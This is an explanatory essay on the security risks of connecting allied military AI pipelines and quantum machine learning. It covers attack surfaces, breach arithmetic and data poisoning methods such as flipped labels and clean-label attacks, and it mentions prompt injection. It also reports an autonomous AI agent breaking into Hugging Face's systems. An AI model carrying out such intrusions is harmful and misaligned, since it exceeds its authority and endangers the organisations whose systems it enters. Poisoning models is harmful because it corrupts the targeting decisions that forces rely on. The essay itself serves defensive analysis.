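# Security risks of connecting allied military AI and quantum machine learning systems

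## What allies are connecting, and where quantum machine learning stands

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from examples to do work for armed forces, such as finding vehicles in drone video or detecting the sound of a submarine in ocean noise. Allies increasingly build and run this software together. Few have much choice, because most countries outside the United States and China do not fully control the data, computing power and advanced models it needs, as an analysis of British policy in War on the Rocks points out. Britain signed an AI partnership with Ukraine on 24 August 2026 and announced another with the United States on 22 September.

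When allies connect their AI systems, an adversary who cannot break into one country's systems may get in through an ally's, and a fault planted in a shared model can reach every force that uses it. Quantum machine learning (QML), in which a quantum computer performs part of the calculation, raises a more distant concern, since a military QML model would draw on much the same data, networks and partners. NATO already has a shared AI system cleared for its classified network, while defence QML is still at the research-contract stage.

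### The AI pipeline

An AI pipeline runs from collecting and labelling data, through training, testing and deployment, to feedback from use. For example, three allies, A, B and C, might build a shared model that recognises military vehicles in aerial images. A has a large air force and supplies most of the images. B flies fewer aircraft but owns the data centre. C is small, contributes a few thousand images of terrain that the others have never photographed, and mainly wants the finished model for its own drones.

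First, aircraft record video, and software cuts it into still frames. Analysts then label the frames by drawing a box round each vehicle and noting whether it is a tank, a lorry or a missile launcher. The model learns what a tank is only from these labels, so if an analyst marks a launcher as a lorry, the model learns to identify launchers of that kind as lorries.

The next step is to train the model, a long list of numbers called parameters that start out more or less random. The training program runs the model on a frame, compares the output with the label, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many millions of times. The allies could gather all the frames at B's data centre and train there, or each could train on its own frames at home and send only the resulting parameter changes, which is called federated learning.

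Engineers then test the model on frames it has not seen and count the vehicles it missed and the false alarms it raised. The test catches only the faults that those frames trigger, so it can miss a fault that someone has hidden on purpose. If the results are good enough, the allies deploy the model on drones and in headquarters. As crews correct its mistakes and the enemy brings up new vehicles or repaints old ones, new frames go back to the labellers. The model's mistakes in use can therefore end up in the data for its successor.

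Ukraine runs a pipeline of this kind. Its platform for training drone AI, Avengers Labs, comes from the team behind DELTA, the software Ukrainian forces use to follow and direct the battle. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that the platform holds 5 million annotated battlefield frames, most of them from DELTA, and that the ministry keeps adding more. A detection system trained on these frames processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and, the ministry claims, finds 70% of all enemy targets in real time. The ministry gave no false-alarm rate or test conditions, so it is hard to judge from this figure how often the system misleads its users.

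How the models are used afterwards is more informative than the percentage. In one common use, an operator picks the target and the drone steers itself over the last stretch. In another, the drone enters an assigned area, looks for a target on its own and acts according to the logic of its mission. Fewer people have a chance to catch a labelling error in the second case.

### Data, models, outputs and computing

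Allies can connect their pipelines by sharing data, models, outputs or computing. Sharing data means exchanging frames, recordings or labels, and sharing a model means putting one set of trained parameters into the equipment of several countries. When allies share outputs, the results of one ally's system, such as a detection on a map or a recommended course of action, go into another's system. Sharing computing means using the same machines or networks to store, train or run any of this. Programmes usually combine two or more of these, and official descriptions do not always make clear which ones a government has agreed to.

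AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, is a fairly clear example of allies sharing a model. During Exercise Talisman Sabre in July 2025, the partners ran AI algorithms for the first time on an Australian P-8A, an aircraft that hunts submarines. The crew drops sonobuoys, floating buoys that listen underwater and radio back what they pick up. The three countries had developed the algorithms together and used them on data from the AUKUS nations' sonobuoys, so they were sharing data as well as a model. The Australian Department of Defence says the software lets forces locate and identify submarines faster than human operators could alone, but it gives no measurements. The flight matters for security because an Australian crew was relying on software that two other governments had helped to write.

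The Army Warfighting Experiment, which the partners held on Salisbury Plain in England in March 2026, focused more on outputs. A shared command hub let them exchange mission data and sensor information in near real time while they tested drones. The Australian Department of Defence does not distinguish raw sensor readings from those a model had already interpreted. The difference matters because C's analysts can examine a frame from ally A themselves, but if A sends only a map symbol meaning "tank here", they have to trust A's model. Connections can also carry commands. In October 2024, operators in the United States controlled uncrewed systems near Jervis Bay in Australia, and operators at Jervis Bay controlled others off the American coast.

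The largest connection is NATO's Maven Smart System, bought from the American software company Palantir. Maven is a decision-support system, software that combines many data sources to inform or recommend military decisions. According to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), a statement by NATO's communications and information agency (NCIA), the agency completed the purchase on 25 March 2025, only six months after NATO set out its requirements. The system is for use within Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs NATO's operations. The statement lists its purposes as intelligence fusion and targeting, battlespace awareness, planning and faster decisions, and names large language models among the kinds of AI involved.

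NATO's Joint Warfare Centre reported in *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025) that Allied Command Operations had deployed Maven across its commands by August 2025. Palantir engineers worked on it with data engineers, programmers and analysts from NATO bodies. According to Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, it reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026, and NATO's security accreditation board cleared it for the alliance's classified network. Arnel David, the American colonel who directs the project, said the clearance covers "everything, including exercises, missions, and activities".

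Maven is useful because it connects so many systems. In comments quoted by Janes, Allied Command Operations said it lets data from older systems, outside applications and custom-built tools be "shared and leveraged in ways that were previously off-limits". Colonel David told an audience that his team had integrated 15 systems in less than a year. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, also reports his view that no platform in the alliance is better at controlling who may see what. He may well be right, but he is the system's chief advocate.

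Maven supports any AI model, and NATO plans to add more. *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability*, from NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, gives models from the French company Mistral and the American company Meta as examples. NATO DIANA, the alliance's programme for defence start-ups, has chosen firms whose AI it will integrate into a cloud environment for operational planning, and Colonel David presented Maven on that occasion as an open and extensible platform. The board therefore accredited a system whose owners intend to keep changing it, and it has to reassess that system each time a new model or data feed arrives, even if it does not formally renew the accreditation.

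Germany and France have not adopted Maven in their own armed forces, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, a Polish report that draws on Reuters. In April 2026 the head of Germany's cyber command ruled out buying it because he found it unthinkable for a private company's employees to have access to a national military database. Louis Mosley, Palantir's head for the United Kingdom and Europe, replies that the customer decides whether company staff take part, and that they would have to be security-cleared citizens of the customer's country.

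Shared computing attracts less notice, perhaps because it looks like routine maintenance. NCIA's annual report for 2025 describes merging several NATO Secret networks into one "multi-tenant" environment for 32 NATO locations, with final acceptance planned for the end of 2027. In a multi-tenant environment, many organisations work on the same machines and software keeps them apart. The agency expects the change to strengthen cyber resilience. A single well-kept system is easier to defend than several neglected ones, but it also means that more systems and data depend on the same defences.

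Britain's agreement with Ukraine lets British companies train AI models on Ukrainian battlefield footage without downloading it. The announcement of 24 August 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* (2026), suggested broader sharing. It promised access to the Avengers "database", fed by thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors across the battlefield, in return for help from British universities, researchers and technology companies. The terms that emerged a month later are narrower. Up to a dozen British companies may train and test their models on the platform, but they work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the frames, as Livingstone (2026) explains in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*. Ukraine anonymises the data and waits for a time before letting outsiders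 use it. Each company must also wait for Ukrainian export-control checks, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua in *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026). The same article describes the document that the two leaders signed as a joint declaration of intent.

Under these terms, Ukraine keeps the frames and the British company keeps the trained model. The arrangement is mostly shared computing, with the data shared only indirectly. This also explains the competing claims about who came first. Germany had concluded a data partnership with Ukraine, built on DELTA, in April 2026 (DroneXL, 2026), while Britain was the first to gain access to the training platform. Denmark followed on 18 November under the same condition. Danish users may train, adjust and evaluate models on the platform and keep the results, but they have no direct access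 to the dataset (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI*, 2026).

One pilot project combines Ukrainian data with British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cable into a sensor that detects intruders. The UK Prime Minister's Office said in August that a British defence site would soon receive it. A defence source told Janes that Britain was also considering using the Avengers data for decision support and target identification (Rozouvan, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*). If that happens, the labels Ukrainian analysts attach to drone frames could influence what British officers see as targets. The labels would do so through a model that a private company trained on a platform that neither the company nor the officers control.

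### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists assess any such system for confidentiality (whether its secrets stay secret), integrity (whether its contents stay accurate) and availability (whether it works when its users need it).

Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information. Ukraine protects it by delaying the Avengers data. A recent drone frame reveals roughly where the drone was flying, and perhaps where its crew is, so Ukraine waits until that information can no longer endanger soldiers still fighting there.

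Integrity means that nobody has altered the information or the model without authority. If someone tampered with the recordings behind the AUKUS sonobuoy algorithms so that the software identified one class of submarine as a merchant ship, the crew of the P-8A would fly over the submarine without recognizing it. Such failures are hard to notice because the software still runs normally and no secret leaks, and a shared model spreads them to each country that installs it.

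Availability means that the system works when its users need it, and an ally or a supplier can disrupt it without any enemy taking part. Ukraine reported in 2026 that terminals for Starshield, a military satellite service that uses SpaceX's Starlink satellites, had stopped working on fast-moving platforms. The loss hampered the interceptor drones Ukraine uses against Russian attacks. TVN24 reported that American officials, Ukrainian officials and SpaceX's head, Elon Musk, gave differing accounts of what had happened. The affair increased European fears about Maven, and Mosley has responded that neither Palantir nor the American government can switch the system off remotely. His assurance does not cover an attack on the data centre or a partner who stops sending data.

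The three properties can conflict. Ukraine's secure perimeter protects the confidentiality of its frames, but a British company that cannot copy the dataset outside it has less opportunity to check the data for errors. The company can also continue training only while the platform is running and Ukraine allows access.

### Quantum machine learning

The systems described so far run on ordinary computers, which work on bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer works on qubits. A qubit is a small physical system, such as the spin of a single electron, that yields 0 or 1 when measured. Before the measurement, physicists describe it by two numbers called amplitudes, one for each result, and the squared size of each amplitude is the probability of that result. Two qubits together need four amplitudes, three need eight, and *n* qubits need 2ⁿ, so an ordinary computer soon runs out of memory when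 simulating a general system of qubits. A quantum circuit is a sequence of operations called gates, which change the amplitudes without measuring the qubits, followed by a measurement at the end.

In a common design for QML, some of the gates carry the data and others carry what the model learns. The smallest possible version has one qubit, which must tell military from civilian vehicles by a single number *x*, say the brightness of the engine in an infrared image. The qubit starts at 0. A first gate rotates it by the angle *x*, and this is data encoding, the step that turns ordinary data into a quantum state. A second gate rotates it in the same direction by a further angle *θ*, which training can adjust. The probability of measuring 1, which will stand for "military", is then

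*P*(1) = sin²((*x* + *θ*)/2).

In this example, a civilian lorry has *x* = 0.2 and a tank has *x* = 1.2, with the angles in radians. If *θ* is 0, about 1% of measurements give a 1 for the lorry and about 32% do for the tank. The model counts anything above 50% as military, so it misses the tank. An ordinary computer compares these answers with the labels and adjusts *θ*. At *θ* = 0.87, the lorry gives 26% and the tank 74%, so the model classifies both correctly. Each measurement yields only a 0 or a 1, so the computer has to run the circuit many times to estimate each percentage.

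This task doesn't need a quantum computer, because a threshold on *x* would do the same job. Researchers hope that circuits with many linked qubits will find patterns that ordinary models miss or find only with a great deal of computation, but it is not yet known whether they will do so on data such as aerial photographs. The toy model shows how little of the pipeline is quantum. Aircraft still collect the images, analysts still label them, and an ordinary computer stores the images and labels and adjusts the angles. A mislabelled launcher would cause errors in a quantum model just as it does in any other. The quantum part adds its own points of failure, including the encoding step and the processor that runs the circuit.

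In August 2025 Australia's defence department announced three contracts under a programme for emerging technologies, two of them for QML. Silicon Quantum Computing, a company in Sydney, is to develop what the department calls a quantum-enhanced machine learning processor, manufactured in Australia. CSIRO, the national science agency, is to develop QML algorithms that detect and mitigate adversarial and spoofing attacks, which try to fool a system with doctored inputs or false signals. The third contract pays four universities to study how to detect misinformation and does not involve quantum computers. The department's release, which The Quantum Insider reprinted in *Silicon Quantum Computing, CSIRO Win Australian Defense Contracts to Build Quantum Tech*, puts the value of all three at 9 million dollars, so the two QML contracts are worth less than that.

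The CSIRO contract is for using QML defensively, to detect attacks on other systems. Whether the quantum detector could itself be attacked is a separate question. Both contracts are national by design. The department describes them in terms of "sovereign" capability and domestic research, and mentions no link to an ally's data or network. The Australian Department of Defence's list of AUKUS activities includes a quantum one, a comparison of four Australian and four American atomic clocks at a laboratory in Washington in June and July 2025. Such clocks may one day help forces navigate without satellites, but they have no bearing on QML because they do not learn from data.

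The risk of connecting QML to allied military AI therefore lies in the future, because these contracts fund processors and algorithms that are still in development and far from being used with a sensor feed or a targeting system. In the invented alliance, the risk would begin when B installed a quantum processor in its data centre and offered A and C time on it. All three would then depend on a machine that only B could inspect, for a model whose images and labels still came from the same sources.

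## Why connecting systems enlarges the attack surface

If B installed that quantum processor and let A and C use it, an attacker could also target the accounts A and C log in with, the connection that carries their data, and the machine itself. These would all become part of the system's attack surface. The usual definition of that term, from the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is all the points on a system's boundary where an attacker could try to get in, take data out or "cause an effect on" the system.

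The attack surface includes any point where an attacker could get in, affect the system or take information out. The page where C uploads its frames is part of it because someone might break in there. A drone's camera is also part of it, because an enemy who repaints a lorry can influence the model without touching an allied computer. So is the screen where officers put questions to the model, because information leaves the system in the answers.

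Manadhata and Wing, as summarised in *A Grounded Theory Based Approach to Characterize Software Attack Surfaces* (2021), tried to measure the attack surface so that two versions of a system could be compared. They counted the functions, channels and data items through which something can pass in or out. By that count, C's arrival adds at least an upload function, a network connection and a stream of frames.

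A system can have a large attack surface and still be well protected. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, distinguishes vulnerabilities from threats. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, and a threat is anything that can exploit it to do harm, on purpose or by accident. Risk depends on both, and on the consequences. B's login page is part of the surface however well B protects it. A guessable password on that page is a vulnerability, a foreign intelligence service that wants the frames is a threat, and the consequence might be stolen footage or a model that no longer recognises launchers.

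Risk therefore does not always rise and fall with the size of the attack surface. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) gives the example of uninstalling a security program, which removes some entry points but may leave the computer less safe. A longer list of entry points is not enough to show that allies endanger themselves by connecting their systems.

### From one more connection to a wider breach

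Connecting allied systems enlarges the attack surface because it adds entry points, passes trust from one partner to the next, makes partners depend on the same components, and lets a successful attacker reach further.

The claim that connecting systems adds entry points is the hardest to dispute. GAO reports that the Pentagon's test office considers any exchange of information a potential access point. Even a system with no internet connection takes in data from discs and USB sticks. AI adds more entry points. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026), a study for the Atlantic Council and NATO's chief scientist, points to enormous datasets, opaque models and plain-language prompts that widen the range of inputs an attacker can use. Each ally also brings people, whom the experts Kunertova consulted considered the most vulnerable part of military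 AI, ahead of data and algorithms. They considered computing power the least vulnerable. When C joins with its few thousand frames, it also brings its labellers and administrators, some of whom will open malicious emails.

When allies connect their systems, each may end up trusting organizations that most agreements between governments don't cover. Country A may inspect B's security, and B may inspect C's, while nobody inspects the firm that C pays to label its images. If B admits anyone C vouches for, A depends on that firm without ever having heard of it. In a similar case in 2013, attackers entered the network of the American retailer Target through a subcontractor for refrigeration, heating and air conditioning. They then reached the payment system, which was not directly connected to the internet but was on the same network, and took data on 41 million customers, according to GAO.

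In a shared AI pipeline, each ally also has to trust whoever supplied the data. C can affect what A's crews see without an account on A's network, because C's labels helped train the model on A's drones. If A falls out with C and cuts the connection, those labels still affect the model's parameters until someone retrains it.

Shared components can expose several partners to the same attack. If A, B and C all use the same free software to cut video into frames, an attacker who has worked out how to exploit a flaw in it in one country can try the same thing in the others. GAO found that many American weapon systems rely on commercial and open-source software and inherit its weaknesses. A patch helps, but attackers can use its public announcement to find the flaw, and the alliance remains at risk until every partner has installed it. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, lost personal data on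 more than 145 million people in 2017 through a flaw it had still not patched by mid-May, although a patch had been available since March.

Finally, GAO warned that attackers who get into one system may be able to reach any other on the connecting networks, and many of the officials it interviewed thought that weapons were at risk when they shared a network with less protected systems. In tests between 2012 and 2017, military testers used fairly simple tools to take control of weapon systems under development, and went largely undetected. Those results are old, and GAO cautioned that engineers may have fixed the flaws before the weapons entered service. The tests show that such takeovers are possible in military systems, but not how well today's systems would resist them.

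### What the arithmetic does and doesn't establish

Suppose that each partner has a probability *p* of suffering a breach in a given year, and that one partner's luck has no bearing on another's. Each then gets through the year safely with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* of them do so with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one breach is whatever remains:

*P*(at least one breach) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

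If each partner's yearly risk of a breach, *p*, is an illustrative 5%, the chance that three partners all escape a breach that year is 0.95³, or about 86%. That leaves a 14% chance of at least one breach. With 32 partners, the number of NATO members, the chance rises to 81%. To lower it to 14%, each partner would have to cut its yearly risk to about 0.5%.

It is easy to read too much into the 81%. Thirty-two countries with no connections whatever would face exactly the same chance that one of them suffers a breach. What the connections change is how much the other 31 have to worry about it. To see this, let *q* be the probability that a breach at one partner reaches your own system. Your yearly risk is then

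1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *pq*)ⁿ⁻¹,

if we leave out breaches that reach you by way of a third country. With *p* at 5% and 32 partners, the result depends heavily on *q*.

| Chance that a partner's breach reaches you (*q*) | Your own yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 0 (no connection) | 5% |
| 1% | 6% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 100% | 81% |

Compartments limit what an intruder can reach from any one place, which lowers *q*. If an alliance keeps *q* near 1%, each member is only slightly less safe than it was alone. I know of no public estimate of *q* for a real military network, and without one, nobody can use the formula to decide whether to connect.

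The same arithmetic explains why allies may spend too little on security. A country on its own that cuts its risk from 5% to 1% gets the whole benefit. If *q* is 100% in an alliance of 32, the same effort cuts its risk only from 81% to 80%. Its finance ministry could reasonably decide that this isn't worth the money, and if every ally's ministry decides the same, none of them will improve their security.

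Breaches are not independent either, because partners use the same components and face the same attackers. Each partner's 5% chance of a breach might include a 2% chance of a single event, such as a flaw in software they all run, that breaches everyone at once. If the remaining breaches are independent, the chance that at least one of the 32 partners is breached falls from 81% to 64%, but the chance that all 32 are breached together rises from practically zero to 2%. An alliance can cope with one compromised member far more easily than with 32, so the simple formula overstates how likely a breach is and badly understates how severe the consequences can be.

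The partners also do not run equal risks. In *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Gerald Mako notes that the three AUKUS countries check and certify the software of autonomous systems differently and hold unequal shares of the data. He is writing about the AI-enabled equipment for uncrewed undersea vehicles that the partners announced on 30 May 2026, with first deliveries due from 2027. He warns that engineers may update the equipment's AI components faster than anyone can validate them, and the three governments, with their different procedures, will fall behind at different rates.

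If the risks in the invented alliance are instead 1% for A, 2% for B and 12% for C, the average is still 5%, and the chance of at least one breach is 15%, hardly different from before. Nearly all of that risk now comes from C. Making A perfectly safe would lower the figure only to 14%, whereas helping C reach B's standard would lower it to 5%. These figures also assume that attackers choose their targets at random. A competent attacker who fails against A will turn to C, so C's 12% may be too low because its partners are well defended.

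### Thirty-two members and one hub

The attack surface depends on how the partners are connected as well as how many there are. If each of 32 members has a direct link to every other, the alliance has 32 × 31 ÷ 2 = 496 links. Somebody has to configure each link at both ends, keep its software up to date and remove the accounts of people who have left. A thirty-third member would add 32 more links. If the members all connect to a central hub instead, there are 32 links, and a new member adds one.

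A hub is in some ways an improvement over direct links, because one skilled team can watch it and one set of rules can govern who sees what. The director of NATO's Maven project makes roughly this case for his system, which draws data from many other systems into one place. Real allied networks, however, mix hubs with direct links.

Replacing direct links with a hub concentrates risk in one place. The hub holds or passes on every member's data, so an intruder there can read traffic that would otherwise have required hundreds of separate break-ins. It also holds the permissions, and anyone who controls those can grant themselves access that every member will treat as legitimate. The hub sends out updates, including faulty ones. If it stops working, all 32 members lose their connection to each other, whereas losing one of 496 direct links leaves the other 495 in place.

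As a rough estimate, if each link has a 0.1% chance of a breach in a year and a breach of a direct link exposes the two members it connects, 496 direct links would expose about one member a year on average. With a hub, breaches of the 32 links would expose about one member every 31 years, but a breach of the hub itself would expose all 32 at once. The hub exposes more members on average only if its own yearly chance of a breach exceeds 3%.

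So a well-defended hub could be the better choice, but the average doesn't account for how many secrets are lost at once, or when. Thirty-two members who lose their secrets one or two at a time over decades can change their codes and carry on, but they may not get the chance if they lose everything on the first day of a war. I would therefore want a hub to be a good deal safer than the break-even figure before calling it an improvement.

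### Suppliers that every partner shares

Allies that track the links between their systems can still overlook the suppliers they share. Cloud companies host their systems, contractors write and maintain their software, and engineers build on open-source packages, which are code that anyone may use for free. These packages often depend on others, so an armed force can end up relying on a volunteer who has no contract with any government. Engineers also download trained models and datasets from public repositories. An attacker who compromises any of these suppliers may be able to reach every partner that uses it without attacking an armed force directly.

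Kunertova considers suppliers a serious route for attacks on military AI, including through hidden functions in vendors' equipment and tampering with cloud systems built from commercial technology. The experts she consulted put espionage in suppliers' private laboratories among the four most likely hostile actions. Their assessment is informed opinion from interviews and a closed workshop, and nobody can check it against a record of cases.

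At least one model repository has been breached. Hugging Face, an American company, runs what Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) describes as a widely used platform for sharing models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, the company announced a break-in. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services, and spread to several groups of internal machines over a weekend. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* covers an earlier incident in which the company suspected that someone had obtained secrets belonging to applications it hosted.

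Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models and datasets, and its check of its published software found no problems. It was still working out whether the intruder had reached partners' or customers' data. This is the company's own account, published within days of the discovery, and it doesn't prove that there was no tampering. The disclosure doesn't mention any armed force. The case shows that an outsider can get inside a repository that many developers depend on, but not that a poisoned model has ever reached a military user this way.

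Hugging Face had established that an AI system carried out the intrusion without step-by-step human direction, but did not know which model was behind it. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its own models had been involved (Fortune, 2026). An alliance that plans only for Russian or Chinese intelligence services would not have planned for this threat. GAO's definition of a threat is more useful here because it covers accidental as well as intentional harm. Hugging Face concluded that companies like it must treat their data and models as "a first-class attack surface", and an armed force that downloads them seems to have at least as much reason to do so.

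### Old vulnerabilities or new ones?

Kunertova would accept much of this but object to the alarm. She argues that military AI creates no vulnerabilities that are new in kind compared with existing cyber risks, such as file theft and database corruption. In the future she considers most plausible, NATO can manage the danger with disciplined everyday security and a resilient power supply. She also notes that attackers need good intelligence beforehand to find the right datasets and processing centres, so a large attack surface does not guarantee an easy attack.

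Saltini (2024) takes the opposite view in *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, a commentary for the European Leadership Network. She argues that AI-enabled systems are vulnerable in ways that traditional military platforms are not. An attacker can alter the training data so that the model learns the wrong patterns, or doctor an image so that the system fails to detect a missile launcher. She also fears that failures in highly networked forces could spread from one system to the next.

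Kunertova's and Saltini's views are closer than they seem. Kunertova lists the same attacks on training data and accepts that AI increases vulnerability by giving hackers more targets. In her view, the difference lies in the consequences, because interference with data or models could damage NATO's ability to see, decide and act once its operations depend on them. Saltini concedes that attacks that simply shut a system down are not unique to AI.

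Disagreement over whether AI creates new kinds of attack is mostly about what counts as a "kind". AI adds none if we sort attacks by their effect, into lost secrets, false information and systems that stop working, but it does if we sort them by how they work. An engineer can find a changed line in a program by comparing it with a trusted copy. The same check may not reveal that a model learned from mislabelled frames, because every file may be exactly the one its makers approved.

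I think Saltini has the stronger argument on this point, because it affects what defenders need to buy. Strong passwords and prompt repairs would have helped Equifax and would help B keep intruders out of its data centre, but they would do nothing about a launcher that C's analyst labelled as a lorry in good faith. Kunertova's position is still useful against the idea that allies need a wholly new discipline before they can connect anything, since a good part of the surface consists of ordinary logins, networks and suppliers. Kunertova's foresight study and Saltini's short commentary offer no measurements, so the dispute rests on reasoning for now.

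### What allies gain by connecting

Keeping allied systems separate is also dangerous. The Atlantic Council's *Fusion on paper or in practice?* argues that NATO has plenty of sensors but fragments their data across national systems that are too slow for the current pace of operations. The paper credits Ukraine's DELTA with cutting the time from detecting a target to engaging it from about 72 hours to roughly two minutes. Allies who refuse to connect for fear of a breach may react too late, even if they keep their secrets.

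The paper's remedy is a federated cloud, in which each country still owns its data but shares some of the processing. Distributed storage and spare processing capacity would keep critical intelligence available even if an attacker compromised individual sites. This is a real advantage. If three sites each hold a full copy of the data and each has a 5% chance of being down on a given day, all three are down together about one day in 8,000.

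Those same copies make theft easier, because a thief needs only one of the three, while a saboteur who wants to deny the allies their data has to disable them all. Connecting systems can therefore improve availability while weakening confidentiality. Whether it makes an alliance safer depends partly on which loss would do more harm, so it may be worth copying old drone footage widely, but probably not the identities of agents.

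Sharing can also help integrity, because allies can check each other's results. Suppose A, B and C each run their own model on the same image, each model is wrong 10% of the time, and they accept any result that at least two models agree on. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If an attacker corrupted C's model and it alone reported a lorry, officers would also have a reason to investigate.

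But if all three run the same shared model, they make the same mistakes, so the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as one alone. Spare sites have the same weakness if they depend on the same cloud provider or the same administrators. Kunertova therefore advises NATO to keep rehearsed backup systems that can pass on information, rather than digitally copy every existing procedure.

Mako sees differences in testing and data as a source of friction within AUKUS, but they would also let one partner notice another's error. Common standards for testing and exchanging data need not remove these differences, though training a single model on a single pool of data would.

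## How poisoned training data can corrupt a military model

If A, B and C train one model on a shared pool of frames, anyone who can alter the pool can alter the model's output for all three forces. Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data so that the model learns something its owner did not intend. The attacker might add frames, doctor existing ones or change their labels. Deleting the bad frames after training does not fix the model unless the allies also retrain it or repair its parameters.

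### Poisoning, trickery and honest mistakes

Military models can also make errors, such as mistaking a missile launcher for a lorry, for reasons other than poisoned training data. In an evasion attack, the enemy alters what a finished model sees, for instance by painting a pattern on the launcher that confuses the model but not a person. A decoy, such as an inflatable tank, would probably also fool an analyst looking at the same picture. Prompt injection works on language models, which receive instructions and documents as one stream of text, so a model may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. An enemy can also give a finished system false information, such as a forged shipping document, which leads it to a wrong answer even though its reasoning is correct. Errors also occur without an enemy, as when a tired analyst mislabels a frame or the model makes a mistake.

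Shaza Arif, writing in December 2025 on The Forge, a website of Australia's Department of Defence, distinguishes poisoning, which happens during training, from evasion, which leaves the training data alone. ExecutiveGov, an American trade publication, uses a wider definition of poisoning that also covers the data a model works on once it is running. The narrower definition is more useful to a defender because it identifies what needs repair. A forged document given to a running model stops doing harm once someone removes it and corrects the conclusions drawn from it, but poisoned frames used in training keep doing harm in every country that installed the model.

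It can be hard to tell from outside whether a model's training data was poisoned or the model was given false information after training. ExecutiveGov cites research on the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that tried to get AI models to repeat Russian propaganda. Researchers at the Atlantic Council later found that popular chatbots cite the network's sites. This would be poisoning if the network's articles had entered the chatbots' training data. But the chatbots may have looked up the sites while answering, in which case the network gave false information to finished models.

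Decoys can also poison training data. Suppose B's drones film inflatable tanks for months, and B's analysts label them "tank", believing they are real. A model trained on those frames may learn to look for features that only the inflatable tanks have. According to ExecutiveGov, the Modern War Institute at West Point, the American military academy, has raised a similar concern that adversaries may manipulate how their vehicles look in the images used to train a target-identification system. They could do this without access to any allied computer if they had a fair idea of who was filming them.

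### The Chinese ship

A recent case shows why the distinctions matter. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. The intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

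An analyst at a special operations command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, which retells CNN's account. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the evidence more closely.

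They called off the operation. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom called the report "entirely false", according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, and the Pentagon did not comment.

None of these accounts describes the episode as data poisoning. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target*, which is about corrupting data as a military strategy, uses the episode only to illustrate the risk of mixing sources.

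| Explanation | What would have had to happen | Where an investigator would look |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone planted training material that taught the chatbot a false link between an ordinary product and nuclear work | The training data and the model |
| Evasion attack | Someone altered an input so that the chatbot misread it, though a person would not have | The exact files the chatbot received |
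| Decoy | Someone made the cargo itself look nuclear | The ship |
| Prompt injection | A page or message contained instructions to the chatbot | The text the chatbot read |
| False data | Someone forged the manifest or planted a misleading message | The manifest and the intercepts |
| Honest error | The chatbot drew a false conclusion from genuine information | Its answer, compared with its sources |

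The public evidence best fits honest error. CNN's sources blamed the chatbot for the misidentification, and Outlook India reports that one of them mentioned AI "hallucinations", or invented statements, elsewhere in the intelligence community. The evidence does not rule out the other explanations, since nobody has published the material the chatbot read or named the product. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that there is also no public information on which checks the report passed before it reached the operation's planners.

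Preventing a repetition requires knowing the cause, because retraining the chatbot would not expose a forged manifest, and a poisoned chatbot could still give a wrong answer about a genuine one. The second use of AI made any of these faults harder to notice because it made a chatbot's guess look like ordinary intelligence.

### Flipped labels, clean labels and backdoors

The simplest way to poison a vehicle model is to flip labels, for example by labelling frames of launchers "lorry". Flipping many labels at random makes the model worse at everything, which shows in its test results. ExecutiveGov repeats a finding that poisoning 3% of the training data lowered accuracy by 11%, a drop that would prompt most engineers to look for the cause. A more careful attacker flips labels for only one type of launcher, which barely changes the overall score.

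Clean-label poisoning alters the training pictures but leaves their labels correct. An image model turns each picture into a list of numbers, called features, that summarise properties such as shape and texture. During training, it draws a boundary between the features of lorries and those of launchers. An attacker can adjust the pixels of a lorry picture so that its features resemble those of one particular launcher, while the change is so slight that an analyst still sees a lorry and correctly labels it "lorry". Training then moves the boundary to put that picture on the lorry side, and the launcher may end up there too.

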